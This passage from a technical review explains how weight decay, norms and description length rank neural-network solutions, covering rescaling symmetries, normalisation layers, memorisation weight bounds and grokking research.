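Suppose one matrix has a single singular value of 2 and another has two singular values of 1. With one layer, their weight decay penalties per layer are 4 and 2, so weight decay favours spreading the stretch over two directions. With two layers, both penalties are 2. With more layers, weight decay favours the single direction, and the penalties are 1.59 and 2 with three layers and 1.15 and 2 with ten. As the number of layers grows, the penalty approaches the matrix's rank. This is the copying rule applied to directions instead of neurons.

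Like the grid of cosine weights, a low-rank matrix can have almost no zeros and still have a short description. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers determine them all, one for each row and one for each column.

Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, show that adding linear layers in front of a single ReLU layer makes weight decay favour functions that vary along only a few directions of the input. In their experiments, networks with more linear layers learned functions that were closer to constant in all other directions. When the data came from a function of only a few directions, a moderate number of linear layers also improved predictions on new inputs. They observed the effect under standard training, which may not reach the global optimum. The two-layer networks that Ardeshir and colleagues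 studied lack this preference.

### Deep networks with ReLUs throughout

Ongie and Parhi extend part of this picture to networks with L layers and a ReLU after every layer except the last. They measure representation cost by the average sum of squared weights per layer, leaving out biases. Scaling a function by α multiplies its cost by |α|^(2/L). The cost of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their costs, because the networks that compute them can run side by side.

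For networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, they prove that the average of two functions can have a higher L2 penalty than either function. For example, suppose one function maps (x₁, x₂) to (ReLU(x₁), 0) and another maps it to (0, ReLU(x₂)). Each has a penalty of 1. Their bounds imply that the average has a penalty of exactly 2 · (½)^(2/L), which is 1 with two layers, 1.26 with three and 1.41 with four. In the linear models of the thermometer example, averaging two different solutions always reduced the L2 penalty. In deep networks, averaging can increase it, so weight decay can favour one of the two functions over their average.

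The resulting limits on size are loose. Ongie and Parhi prove that some optimal network has at most N² neurons in each hidden layer, where N is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that allows a million neurons per layer. Hidden neurons can also be copied without changing the norm, so any optimal network has wider versions with the same norm.

In very deep networks with one output, the cost per layer also becomes nearly the same for simple and complicated nonconstant functions. Ongie and Parhi describe results by Jacot on piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces. As depth grows, the cost per layer ends up between two measures of rank. The lower one is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can respond to small changes in the input. The upper one is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the function can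 be computed. Jacot conjectured that the cost per layer converges to the upper one. For a nonconstant function with one output, both measures equal 1, because the output itself can serve as the only intermediate value. The cost per layer therefore approaches 1 both for a function with a single bend and for a zigzag with a million pieces.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, compare this cost with the path norm, which is calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products. They note that penalties which add up the sizes of neurons encourage whole neurons to vanish, while the constraints behind the path norm only encourage each neuron to have few non-zero incoming weights.

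The sum of squared weights and the path norm can differ greatly for functions with one input. The tent function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it ten times gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A deep network can compute this zigzag with 20 hidden neurons and squared weights that add up to 382. A two-layer network needs more than 1,000 neurons and a total weight of about 2 million, because each of the 1,023 bends changes the slope by 2,048. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks with one input, adding any number of layers can reduce the norm they study by at most a fixed factor. The zigzag's path norm therefore remains huge at any depth.

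They attribute the difference to rescaling that compounds across layers. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer network without biases multiplies its output by 1,024 but the sum of its squared weights by only 4. Since "apply the tent function ten times" is a short program, the deep network's sum of squares agrees with description length in this example, but the path norm does not.

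## Can the same function be given a different norm by rescaling its weights?

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can increase their norm without limit while leaving the function unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weight by c doesn't change its output. For example, the neuron a·ReLU(wx) computes the same function with w = 1, a = 1 as with w = 100, a = 0.01, but the squared norm rises from 2 to about 10,000 and the L1 norm from 2 to 100.01. The parameter count and the L0 measure are 2 in both cases.

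Each hidden neuron has its own factor c, so a network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 1,000 scales that can be changed without affecting the output. Ongie and Parhi conclude that the weights alone do not capture the complexity of a function. They instead use the representation cost, the smallest norm among all the weights that produce the function. In this example it is a squared norm of 2, however large the norms of the rescaled versions are. Rescaling is therefore an argument against measuring complexity by the norm of one particular set of weights, but not against measuring it by the smallest norm.

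The symmetry is exact only for ReLU and similar activations. Many recent networks use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and Nakhleh and Nowak point out that rescaling the input changes the function's shape. At x = 1, a GELU neuron with input and output weights (1, 1) outputs 0.84, while one with weights (100, 0.01) outputs 1.00 and one with (0.01, 100) outputs 0.50. Large input weights make the neuron behave like a ReLU and small ones make it nearly linear, so the split between the two weights affects the function.

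### How weight decay settles the scale

Among the rescaled versions of a ReLU neuron, the one whose input and output weights have equal size has the smallest penalty on squared weights, as derived in the previous section. Gradient descent without that penalty does not move the weights towards this balance. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that at every hidden ReLU neuron, multiplying each input weight (and the bias) by its gradient and adding the products gives the same total as doing this for the output weights. For the weights (100, 0.01) and an input of 1, the gradients are proportional to 0.01 and 100, so the two products are equal. If the steps are tiny, training therefore changes the squared size of the input weights (including the bias) and the output weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant.

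Weight decay shrinks the difference between the squared weights. If each step shrinks every weight by 0.01 percent, the difference falls by 0.02 percent per step. With starting weights of (100, 0.01), the difference takes about 46,000 steps to fall from 10,000 to 1. If the output stays the same, the squared norm is still about 183 after 20,000 steps, compared with 2 for the balanced version.

Real training takes larger steps on random batches of data, which adds noise. According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), weight decay always reduces the imbalance, whereas noise can increase or reduce it. Training can therefore leave the weights unbalanced. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) reports that ReLU autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their input, had larger output weights than input weights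 after training.

### Why raw norms of trained networks do not compare

A larger norm in one of two trained networks may therefore mean only that it started further from balance or trained for less time. The starting scale also affects which function training finds. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, illustrate this with a single gradient step of size 1 on an input of 1, where a larger output would reduce the loss. The step adds a to w and w to a. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function before the step. Afterward, the first pair becomes (2, 2), which outputs 4, and the second becomes (100.01, 100.01), which outputs about 10,002.

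They also tested this on handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. They rescaled randomly chosen neurons by factors of around 10. This left the initial function unchanged, but ordinary gradient descent then performed far worse than from the balanced start.

The optimizer's settings matter as well. AdamW, a common optimizer with decoupled weight decay, takes steps whose size depends little on the size of the gradient. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, give the norm at which a weight matrix with K rows and C columns settles:

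‖W‖ ≈ √(K · C · η/λ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, the norm is about 100. Raising λ to 0.04 halves it. The formula has no term for the task or the complexity of the function, so comparing the norms of two such matrices may only show how their training settings differed.

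### Normalisation layers

For ReLU networks, minimising over all rescalings gives a meaningful cost. Normalisation layers remove even that. These layers, which most modern networks contain, bring the signals inside the network to a standard size. Batch normalisation takes one neuron's weighted sums over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same over all the neurons of a layer for a single example. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

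RMSNorm(z) = z / √((z₁² + … + zₖ²)/k)

If the weighted sums are (3, 4), their root mean square is 3.54, and dividing by it gives an output of (0.85, 1.13). Making the weights a thousand times smaller turns the sums into (0.003, 0.004) and the root mean square into 0.00354, so the output is the same. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the output does change once the weights are small enough. For layer and RMS normalisation, the whole weight matrix has to shrink by the same factor, because shrinking one neuron's weights alone would change its sum relative to the others.

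Dividing normalised weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but makes their squared norm a million times smaller, and they can be shrunk further without limit. Their L1 and L2 norms can therefore be brought arbitrarily close to zero for every function these weights can help compute, so neither norm can rank the solutions for these layers. L0, the number of nonzero weights, can still rank them because rescaling does not change it. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concludes that the L2 penalty makes these weights small but does not make the function simpler.

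### What weight decay does instead

Weight decay still improves networks with normalisation layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that it raised the accuracy of an image classifier with batch normalisation from 73.6 to 77.7 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Van Laarhoven and later researchers attribute the improvement to weight decay changing how fast the network learns.

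Only the direction of the weights affects the output of a normalised layer, so the effective learning rate depends on how far each step turns them. If the weights are ten times smaller, the gradient is ten times larger, because the same small change to a weight has ten times the effect. The step is then ten times larger and the weights ten times shorter, so their direction turns a hundred times as far. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², and weight decay raises it by reducing ‖w‖.

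The norm does not fall all the way to zero because the gradient steps push it back up. Rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights, and a step at right angles always makes them longer. Write s for the typical size of the gradient when the weights have norm 1. Each step then adds about η²s²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

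‖w‖⁴ = ηs²/(2λ)

The norm is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. Substituting it into η/‖w‖² gives an effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ), so quadrupling either the weight decay λ or η doubles the effective learning rate. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints √(η/λ), but this does not follow from its formulas.) In Van Laarhoven's experiments on small images, the best learning rate for gradient descent was inversely proportional to λ, as this predicts. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, the effect of λ almost disappeared, except at large values of λ.

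Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They trained one network with weight decay and recorded each layer's norm after every pass through the data. They then trained a second network without weight decay, but rescaled its layers to the recorded norms after each pass. This rescaling does not affect the network's predictions, yet it closed almost the whole gap in accuracy between training with and without weight decay. A preference for functions with smaller weights cannot explain this result, because the second network had no penalty on its weights.

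Other analyses disagree about whether the norm settles. Amin (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, solved a small normalised regression model exactly and found that the balance point is unstable at a constant learning rate. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that shrinking the normalised weights tenfold makes the curvature of the loss in those directions a hundred times larger. Below a certain norm, gradient descent overshoots and the loss jumps. They saw more of these jumps under stronger weight decay in a Transformer (the architecture behind large language models) with 187 million parameters. Training therefore cannot keep shrinking the norm towards zero, even though a smaller norm always lowers the penalty.

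Training could still indirectly favor simpler functions, since a higher effective learning rate makes training noisier, and researchers have linked this noise to better predictions on new data. But a preference that works through noise need not follow the L2 ranking. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft, compares ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The other penalty subtracts the same amount from each, which removes the small ones first and changes the matrix's direction.

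Li trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 97 on 40 percent of the possible sums. With the alternative penalty, accuracy on the remaining sums passed 95 percent within 3,000 steps, and the effective rank of some attention matrices fell from about 35 to about 3. With ordinary weight decay, accuracy stayed below 50 percent over the same period and the rank stayed near 25. The draft covers essentially one task, has no confidence intervals across repeated runs, and does not establish that the fall in rank caused the improvement.

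### The weights that still carry scale

Most networks have no normalisation after their output layer, so doubling the output weights doubles the scores. Normalisation layers usually multiply their result by a trained number, the gain. In van Laarhoven's analysis, the gains in the last normalisation layer are the only weights that the L2 penalty really constrains, but training recipes often exempt gains from weight decay. When they are exempt, making the gains before the output layer a thousand times larger and the output weights a thousand times smaller preserves every score but cuts the penalty on the output weights by a factor of a million.

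Transformers have both kinds of weights. In a common design, each block reads a normalised copy of a running total and adds its own result to that total. Shrinking one block's contribution changes the function, because that block then counts for less relative to the others. Shrinking every contribution by the same factor, including the initial one from the input, doesn't change the function. So only the relative sizes of the weights that produce these contributions matter. The scale of the matrices that control attention (how much each position in the text draws on the others) also matters, unless the design normalises their outputs too. Li and colleagues therefore describe practical Transformers as not strictly scale-invariant.

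A complexity measure based on a Transformer's total weight norm therefore combines weights whose size affects the function, weights whose size matters only relative to other weights, and weights whose size reflects the training settings.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

The path norm removes the neuron-by-neuron freedom of ReLU networks. Its general form raises each route's product of weights to a power p before adding, and p = 1 gives the version described earlier:

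path norm = (sum over routes of |product of the weights|^p)^(1/p)

The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both have a path norm of 1, because rescaling multiplies the weights into a neuron by some factor c and divides the weights out of it by c, which leaves their products unchanged. Each rescaled version of a network has a largest norm among the weights entering any one neuron. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the path norm is the smallest value of this largest norm over all rescalings, raised to the power of the depth. Listing every route through a deep network would take too long, but a single pass through the layers gives the same number. Their training method, Path-SGD, measures steps by the path norm, and it turns both versions of the example neuron into networks that output 4.

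The choice of p brings back the disagreement between L1 and L2. Splitting a neuron with weights (1, 1) into four copies with weights (½, ½) gives four paths, each with a weight product of ¼. With p = 1 the path norm is still 1, but with p = 2 it falls to ½, so the split version ranks as simpler. The path norm also fails for networks with normalisation layers, because dividing the weights before such a layer by a thousand divides the products by a thousand without changing the function.

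The normalised margin removes a different freedom, that of multiplying all the weights by the same number. For a network of homogeneity degree L, it is

normalised margin = (smallest gap between the correct score and the best wrong score) / ‖θ‖^L

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of all the weights. Rescaling a single neuron still changes the result. A classifier built from the (100, 0.01) neuron has a normalised margin 5,000 times smaller than the same classifier built from (1, 1). Dividing by the path norm instead of ‖θ‖^L gives a margin that neither operation changes.

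In networks with normalisation layers, the scores scale with different powers of different weights, and the size of some weights has no effect on them. Shrinking those weights would increase the normalised margin without changing any prediction. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) extended the theory of margins to such networks in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assuming an exponential loss and training that has already classified every example correctly. They found that training then favours a small norm for only some of the weights, and used simple examples to show that this can make the classifier less robust.

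Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proposes to weight each parameter by its effect on the output:

R_lin(θ) = |θ₁| · ‖∂f/∂θ₁‖ + |θ₂| · ‖∂f/∂θ₂‖ + …

The factor ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖ is the root-mean-square change in the output, over typical inputs, per unit of change in parameter i. For the weights (100, 0.01), the derivative with respect to the large weight is proportional to 0.01 and the derivative with respect to the small one is proportional to 100. Multiplying each weight by its derivative and adding the results gives a total proportional to 1 + 1 = 2, the same as for (1, 1). Jacot defines the measure for networks without normalisation layers, but the same cancellation works in networks that have them: when the weights before the layer become a thousand times smaller, their derivatives become a thousand times larger. A neuron that is never active on typical inputs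 adds nothing to this measure, but it increases both the weight decay penalty and the path norm.

The formula comes from estimating how many connections a network can lose. One way to remove connections is to multiply each weight by a random factor that averages 1 but is often 0, with zeros more frequent where |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖ is small. To a first approximation, keeping the typical error from this removal to ε requires at most R_lin²/ε² connections. For R_lin = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 connections, whether the original network had a million or a billion. The approximation ignores interactions between the removed weights, so Jacot's theorem about circuit size uses a more complicated measure, which is never less than half of R_lin.

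The table compares the measures. Its third column assumes a network without biases or normalisation layers, where multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the size of the scores but not which answer scores highest.

| Measure | Rescaling one ReLU neuron | Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer | Multiplying all weights by one number | Splitting a ReLU neuron into copies |
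|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Number of non-zero weights | same | same | same | changes |
| Path norm, p = 1 | same | changes | changes | same |
| Normalised margin | changes | changes | same | same |
| Margin divided by path norm, p = 1 | same | changes | same | same |
| Jacot's R_lin | same | same | changes | same |

### Conventions in description length

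Description length also depends on choices unrelated to the function, such as the code used to write the weights. In the fraction code from the linear examples, the weights (1, 1) take 10 bits and (100, 0.01) take 36. In the usual 32-bit format for computer arithmetic, both pairs take 64 bits. That format stores each weight's power of two separately, so rescaling a neuron by 1,024 changes only that part of each weight.

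Another choice is the precision. A code that stores weights in steps of 1/128 can represent 1 and 100 exactly, but it rounds 0.01 to 1/128, or about 0.0078. This makes the rescaled neuron's output about 22 percent too small, so the two versions no longer compute the same function.

The programming language is a third choice, and theorists also have to decide which parts of a computation to count. Jacot, for example, measures the size of the circuit that produces the output in binary digits, but does not count the step that turns these digits into a number. Multiplying the function by 1,000 therefore leaves his measure unchanged but raises the representation cost.

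Rescaling affects description length far less than it affects the norm. With c equal to one million, the squared norm of the example neuron rises from 2 to a trillion, while the fraction code needs 88 bits instead of 10. The description can also use whichever scale takes the fewest bits. For weights before a normalisation layer, the norm can be made arbitrarily small without changing the function, but the shortest description still has to specify the direction of the weights, and some directions take more bits than others.

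## How small can the weights of a memorized lookup table be?

In the three-feature example, every new training answer needed its own feature, so the L1 norm of the lookup table grew by 1 per example. A network with hidden neurons can use much less weight, because one neuron can help store many answers. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, worked out how much total weight such a table needs. They include biases, so each neuron contributes |a|·√(‖w‖² + b²) to the total.

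The hardest case for a network is pure noise, such as n random inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, each labeled 1 or −1 by a coin flip. No rule predicts the labels, so the network can only store them. When d is large, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they are well spread out.

### Building the table

The most direct table has one neuron per example. The neuron for example i computes

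yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ·x − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the largest value of xᵢ·x at any other example. The neuron outputs the right label at its own example and 0 at all the others. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, b is typically about 0.37 and each neuron costs about 1.7, for a total weight of roughly 17,000.

In 1988 Eric Baum found a much narrower network made of neurons that output only 0 or 1, and Bubeck and colleagues adapted it to ReLU. Pick d of the examples. A flat surface u·x = b passes through all of them and, for random inputs, misses the rest. Now take the difference of two neurons, divided by a small number δ:

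[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)] / δ

The pair's output equals v·x on one side of the surface and 0 on the other, except very close to the surface. Subtracting another such pair, with the surface shifted slightly, leaves v·x at the d chosen examples and 0 at all the others. Since v has d entries, it can be chosen to satisfy the d equations v·xᵢ = yᵢ. Four neurons therefore store d labels, and about 4n/d neurons store all n. A neuron has d + 2 weights, so a network with far fewer than n/d neurons would have fewer weights than labels.

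The narrow network needs larger weights. Some of the other examples lie extremely close to each surface, so δ has to be of order 1/(n√d). Dividing by δ gives a typical neuron a weight of order n√d, and the whole network a total weight of order n²/√d.

The tangent-kernel network is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. It uses the same kind of pair but draws u at random and sets v to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples on the active side. Each pair fits many labels slightly, and later pairs fit the errors that remain. About n/d neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Montanari and Zhong proved in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2022) that, for random inputs, a closely related model can fit any labels at roughly this width, and that gradient descent finds the fit. In their simulations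 with 20-dimensional inputs, the training error vanished once the number of trained weights passed the number of examples. But each pair still divides by a tiny δ, and Bubeck and colleagues estimate a total weight of at least order n^1.5.

Their own construction, the harmonic network, avoids the small δ. It also adds neurons one at a time to fit the remaining errors, so the task reduces to finding one neuron with small weights whose outputs correlate with the labels. The tangent pair does this by approximating a derivative, which isolates the part of a neuron's response proportional to the change v, but higher powers of v distort the approximation unless the step δ is tiny.

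Taking steps in complex directions cancels the higher powers. For example, the function t³ has slope 3 at t = 1. A difference with step 1 gives [(1 + 1)³ − (1 − 1)³]/2 = 4, because the cubic term does not cancel. But the average of (1 + a)³/a over a = 1, −1, i and −i, where i is the square root of −1, is exactly 3. Averaging over the whole circle of complex numbers of size 1 gives the exact slope for every polynomial, whatever the size of the step.

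ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so the construction starts with a complex polynomial. The real part of this polynomial is a sum of ordinary polynomials, each depending on one weighted sum of the inputs. Over a bounded range, each of these is, up to scale, an average of ReLUs with different bend points and positive or negative signs. At least one of those ReLUs must correlate with the labels as well as the average does, and the network uses such a ReLU as a neuron. The resulting network has about n/d neurons and a total weight of about √n, up to logarithms and a factor that grows with the required accuracy. It may leave up to about d of the n examples unfitted.

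The table gives orders of magnitude for n = 10,000 and d = 100. It omits logarithms, the dependence on accuracy, and all constants except the 4 in the ReLU version of Baum's network and the 8 in the lower bound.

| Network | Neurons | Total weight | Neurons in the example | Total weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | n | n | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ReLU version of Baum's network | 4n/d | n²/√d | 400 | 10,000,000 |
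| Tangent-kernel network | n/d | at least n^1.5 | 100 | at least 1,000,000 |
| Harmonic network | n/d | √n | 100 | 100 |
| Lower bound for any width | – | √n/8 | – | 12.5 |

The harmonic row describes growth rates and is not a guarantee at this size. The proven bound on the number of neurons contains the factor log(n)^(m² + m), where m is the degree of the polynomial. In this example m must be at least 7, so the factor is about 10⁵⁴.

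Even so, the table shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to their size. The tangent-kernel and harmonic networks both have about 10,000 weights, but their total weights differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

### Why the table cannot be much lighter

No ReLU network, however wide, can store n random labels with a total weight far below √n. The proof shows that a single neuron of size 1 cannot fit random labels well, so a network that fits them needs many neurons or large ones.

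Suppose a network f cuts the average squared error to at most ½, where a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. Let c be the average of yᵢf(xᵢ). Since yᵢ² = 1, the average of f(xᵢ)² is at least c², so the average squared error is at least

c² − 2c + 1 = (1 − c)²

This can be at most ½ only if c is at least 0.29.

Next, let M be the largest absolute value of

y₁ReLU(w·x₁ + b) + … + yₙReLU(w·xₙ + b)

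for any neuron with ‖w‖² + b² = 1. The network is a sum of such neurons, scaled by amounts that add up to its total weight W. Hence cn ≤ W·M, and W is at least 0.29n/M.

We still need to bound M, which is easier if we write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. For the linear part, the sum of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is largest when (w, b) points along the vector (Σyᵢxᵢ, Σyᵢ), and its largest value is the length of that vector. The coin flips yᵢ are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the mean squared length is n + n = 2n. The mean length is therefore at most √(2n).

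For the half with |z|, by Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a function of slope at most 1 to every term cannot raise the expected maximum. The largest positive value is therefore at most √(2n) on average, and by symmetry so is the size of the largest negative value, so their sum is at most 2√(2n) on average. Adding half of each bound shows that the mean of M is at most 1.5√(2n), or about 2.12√n.

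At least one labelling has an M no larger than the mean, so its W is at least 0.29n/(2.12√n), which exceeds √n/8. For at least half of all labellings, M is at most twice the mean, so W is at least √n/15. Bubeck and colleagues state the √n/8 bound, but their printed proof omits the absolute value needed for neurons with negative output weights. Splitting the ReLU in two handles those neurons without changing the constant.

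### The same table in bits

Random labels almost never have a short description. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 1,000 can save more than 10 bits. Storing 10,000 random labels therefore takes about 10,000 bits, and storing a million takes about a million. The total weight of the best table grows only as √n, up to logarithmic factors, so it increases about tenfold over the same range. At n = 10,000, another random label adds about one bit to the description and about 0.005 to √n.

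The harmonic network has about 10,000 weights, roughly one for each of the 10,000 bits it has to store, and the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of labels. Counting parameters therefore ranks the network much as counting bits does. The norm ranks it as smaller because it measures the size of the weights, while the labels are stored in the weights' exact values.

Suppose the labels follow a rule that takes 100 bits to write down, and a network needs a total weight of 50 to compute it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the table has the smaller total weight up to about 50² = 2,500 examples, but the rule has the shorter description from about 100 examples onwards. Between those two sizes, the network with the smaller weights is not the one with the shorter description. This range can be far wider for a rule that needs a very large total weight, such as parity.

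The √n law depends on the inputs being well spread out. A network's slope can't exceed its total weight, so fitting labels 1 and −1 at two inputs 0.01 apart requires a total weight of at least 200, however few examples there are. The required weight grows as the two inputs get closer, although each label still takes only one bit.

Trained networks don't store random labels one by one either. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with random labels in place of the real ones. The width needed to fit the labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of examples. The number of weights in such networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so it rose as about the 0.8 power, a little more slowly than the number of labels. The number of passes needed to learn an example fell as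 the dataset grew, which should not happen if the network stores each label separately. Twenty networks that had learned the same random labels disagreed on new images, so the training data did not determine a single table.

### When a rule beats the table

In 2021 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could fit every training example, fail on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly start answering almost all of them correctly, which they called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to weight decay, which favors a general rule over a memorized lookup table.

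They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small norm. Once every answer is right, larger scores still reduce the training loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Together these effects favour the more efficient circuit. In this account, grokking requires a memorizing circuit that the network learns quickly and a more efficient general rule that it learns slowly. The network first memorizes, then later shifts its norm from the memorized table to the rule.

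Whether weight decay removes the table completely or only shrinks it depends on the homogeneity degree κ, as in the copying examples. Varma and colleagues prove this for circuits that give identical scores on the training data, assuming that each circuit's norm grows like its output to the power 1/κ. If κ is 2 or more, only the circuit with the smallest norm contributes to the output at the optimum. If κ is below 2, every circuit contributes. In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and the table's norm was twice the rule's, so by the theorem the rule contributes eight times as much as the table.

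A table must change for almost every new example, while a correct rule already predicts it, so the norm a table needs for a given score should grow with the dataset while the rule's stays constant. The table should need the smaller norm when there are only a few examples. The two need the same norm at some larger, critical dataset size, and weight decay should favour the rule only above that size. The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, because it does not affect which circuit needs the smaller norm.

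### Testing the critical size

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer Transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible sums. They measured the weight norm needed for a table alone by training networks on random labels. For the rule alone, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those whose scores came almost entirely from the known trigonometric solution. For a given score, the norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks but not in the networks that used the rule. The norms varied a lot between random starts, and some memorizing networks reached the same score with smaller norms than networks that used the rule.

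They then took networks that had learned the rule from all the sums and continued training them on a small subset. If the subset was below a certain size, the networks lost the rule and went back to memorizing, although the subset contained no new information. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. As the subset shrank, accuracy on the removed examples fell sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero, at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. They also found ungrokking on other arithmetic tasks, and for most of them the transition point was again independent of weight decay.

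Close to the critical size, a network might also learn a mixture of table and rule. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55 percent accuracy for ten million passes through the data, then reached 100 percent as its norm suddenly dropped.

The results do not give a single critical size. A network that started from the rule had about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

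Even the lowest of these figures is far above the number of examples at which the rule becomes shorter than a list of labels. The expression (a+b)%113 takes nine characters, or 72 bits, and each label takes log₂(113), or about 6.8 bits, so the list is longer from the eleventh example onwards. If ungrokking marks the point where the two norms are equal, weight decay still favours the table for several hundred examples after that.

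### What later work has confirmed or changed

The explanation depends on weight decay, but researchers have also seen grokking without it, although grokking is then slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own. Penalties other than the L2 norm can also cause grokking.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, present stronger evidence against the account. They found no grokking on modular addition and subtraction with 25 percent of the examples or less. But a network trained to imitate one that had already learned addition modulo 113 learned addition modulo 107 from 20 percent of the examples, without weight decay and with a rising norm. This shows that a falling norm isn't necessary. It is weaker evidence about which circuit is more efficient, because the imitated network's probabilities give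 the learner information that the labels don't contain. A rising norm is also compatible with a more efficient circuit, since efficiency depends on the norm relative to the size of the scores.

Their 25 percent threshold probably reflects how long they trained more than the weight norm. They trained for at most 30,000 passes through the data, whereas Varma and colleagues' network, which learned the rule from 12 percent of the examples, took about 18 million. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also treats grokking as a race between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize, and tests this on modular division. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) distinguishes the smallest dataset that permits generalization from the one that makes it fastest.

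Several studies looked for a fixed norm at which grokking happens. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width had similar typical weight sizes when they grokked, even though they grokked at different speeds. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two. How fast the norm fell predicted how long grokking took, but its value at memorization did not.

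These are correlations, so Truong, Doan and colleagues intervened on the norm in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). They first trained small networks on modular addition and recorded the norm at which each one grokked. They then retrained them from the same starting point, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks grokked at every norm from 85 to 115 percent of that value, and holding the norm 10 percentage points higher roughly doubled the time they took to grok. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training brought the norm back.

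So the norm controls when the network switches from the table to the rule, but the switch doesn't require a particular norm. This fits the efficiency account, since a network with a fixed norm can still raise its scores by moving norm from the table to the rule. Layer normalisation changed the effect, which is consistent with its separating the size of the weights from the function the network computes.

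*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested the account by changing how networks learn. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation and several alternatives grokked modular addition, but those trained with other rules fitted the training examples and stayed near zero accuracy on new ones for 15,000 passes. Weight decay normally removes weight along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged, but a training signal that isn't the gradient of the loss can keep weight there. In all nine set-ups, the norm in those directions at the end of training separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't, without overlap.

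Outside arithmetic, grokking may not replace a memorized table with a rule. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared Transformers before and after grokking on tasks that require combining facts. Both followed the same reasoning paths, and grokking only connected memorized facts to a circuit that was already there. With enough examples of combined facts, models performed as well without the long extra training. Varma and colleagues had expected realistic tasks to be less clear-cut than modular addition, because a language model needs many circuits that differ in weight size and learning speed, whereas modular addition has only a rule that needs small weights and a table that needs large ones.

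## Why does parity, which has a one-line program, need large weights?

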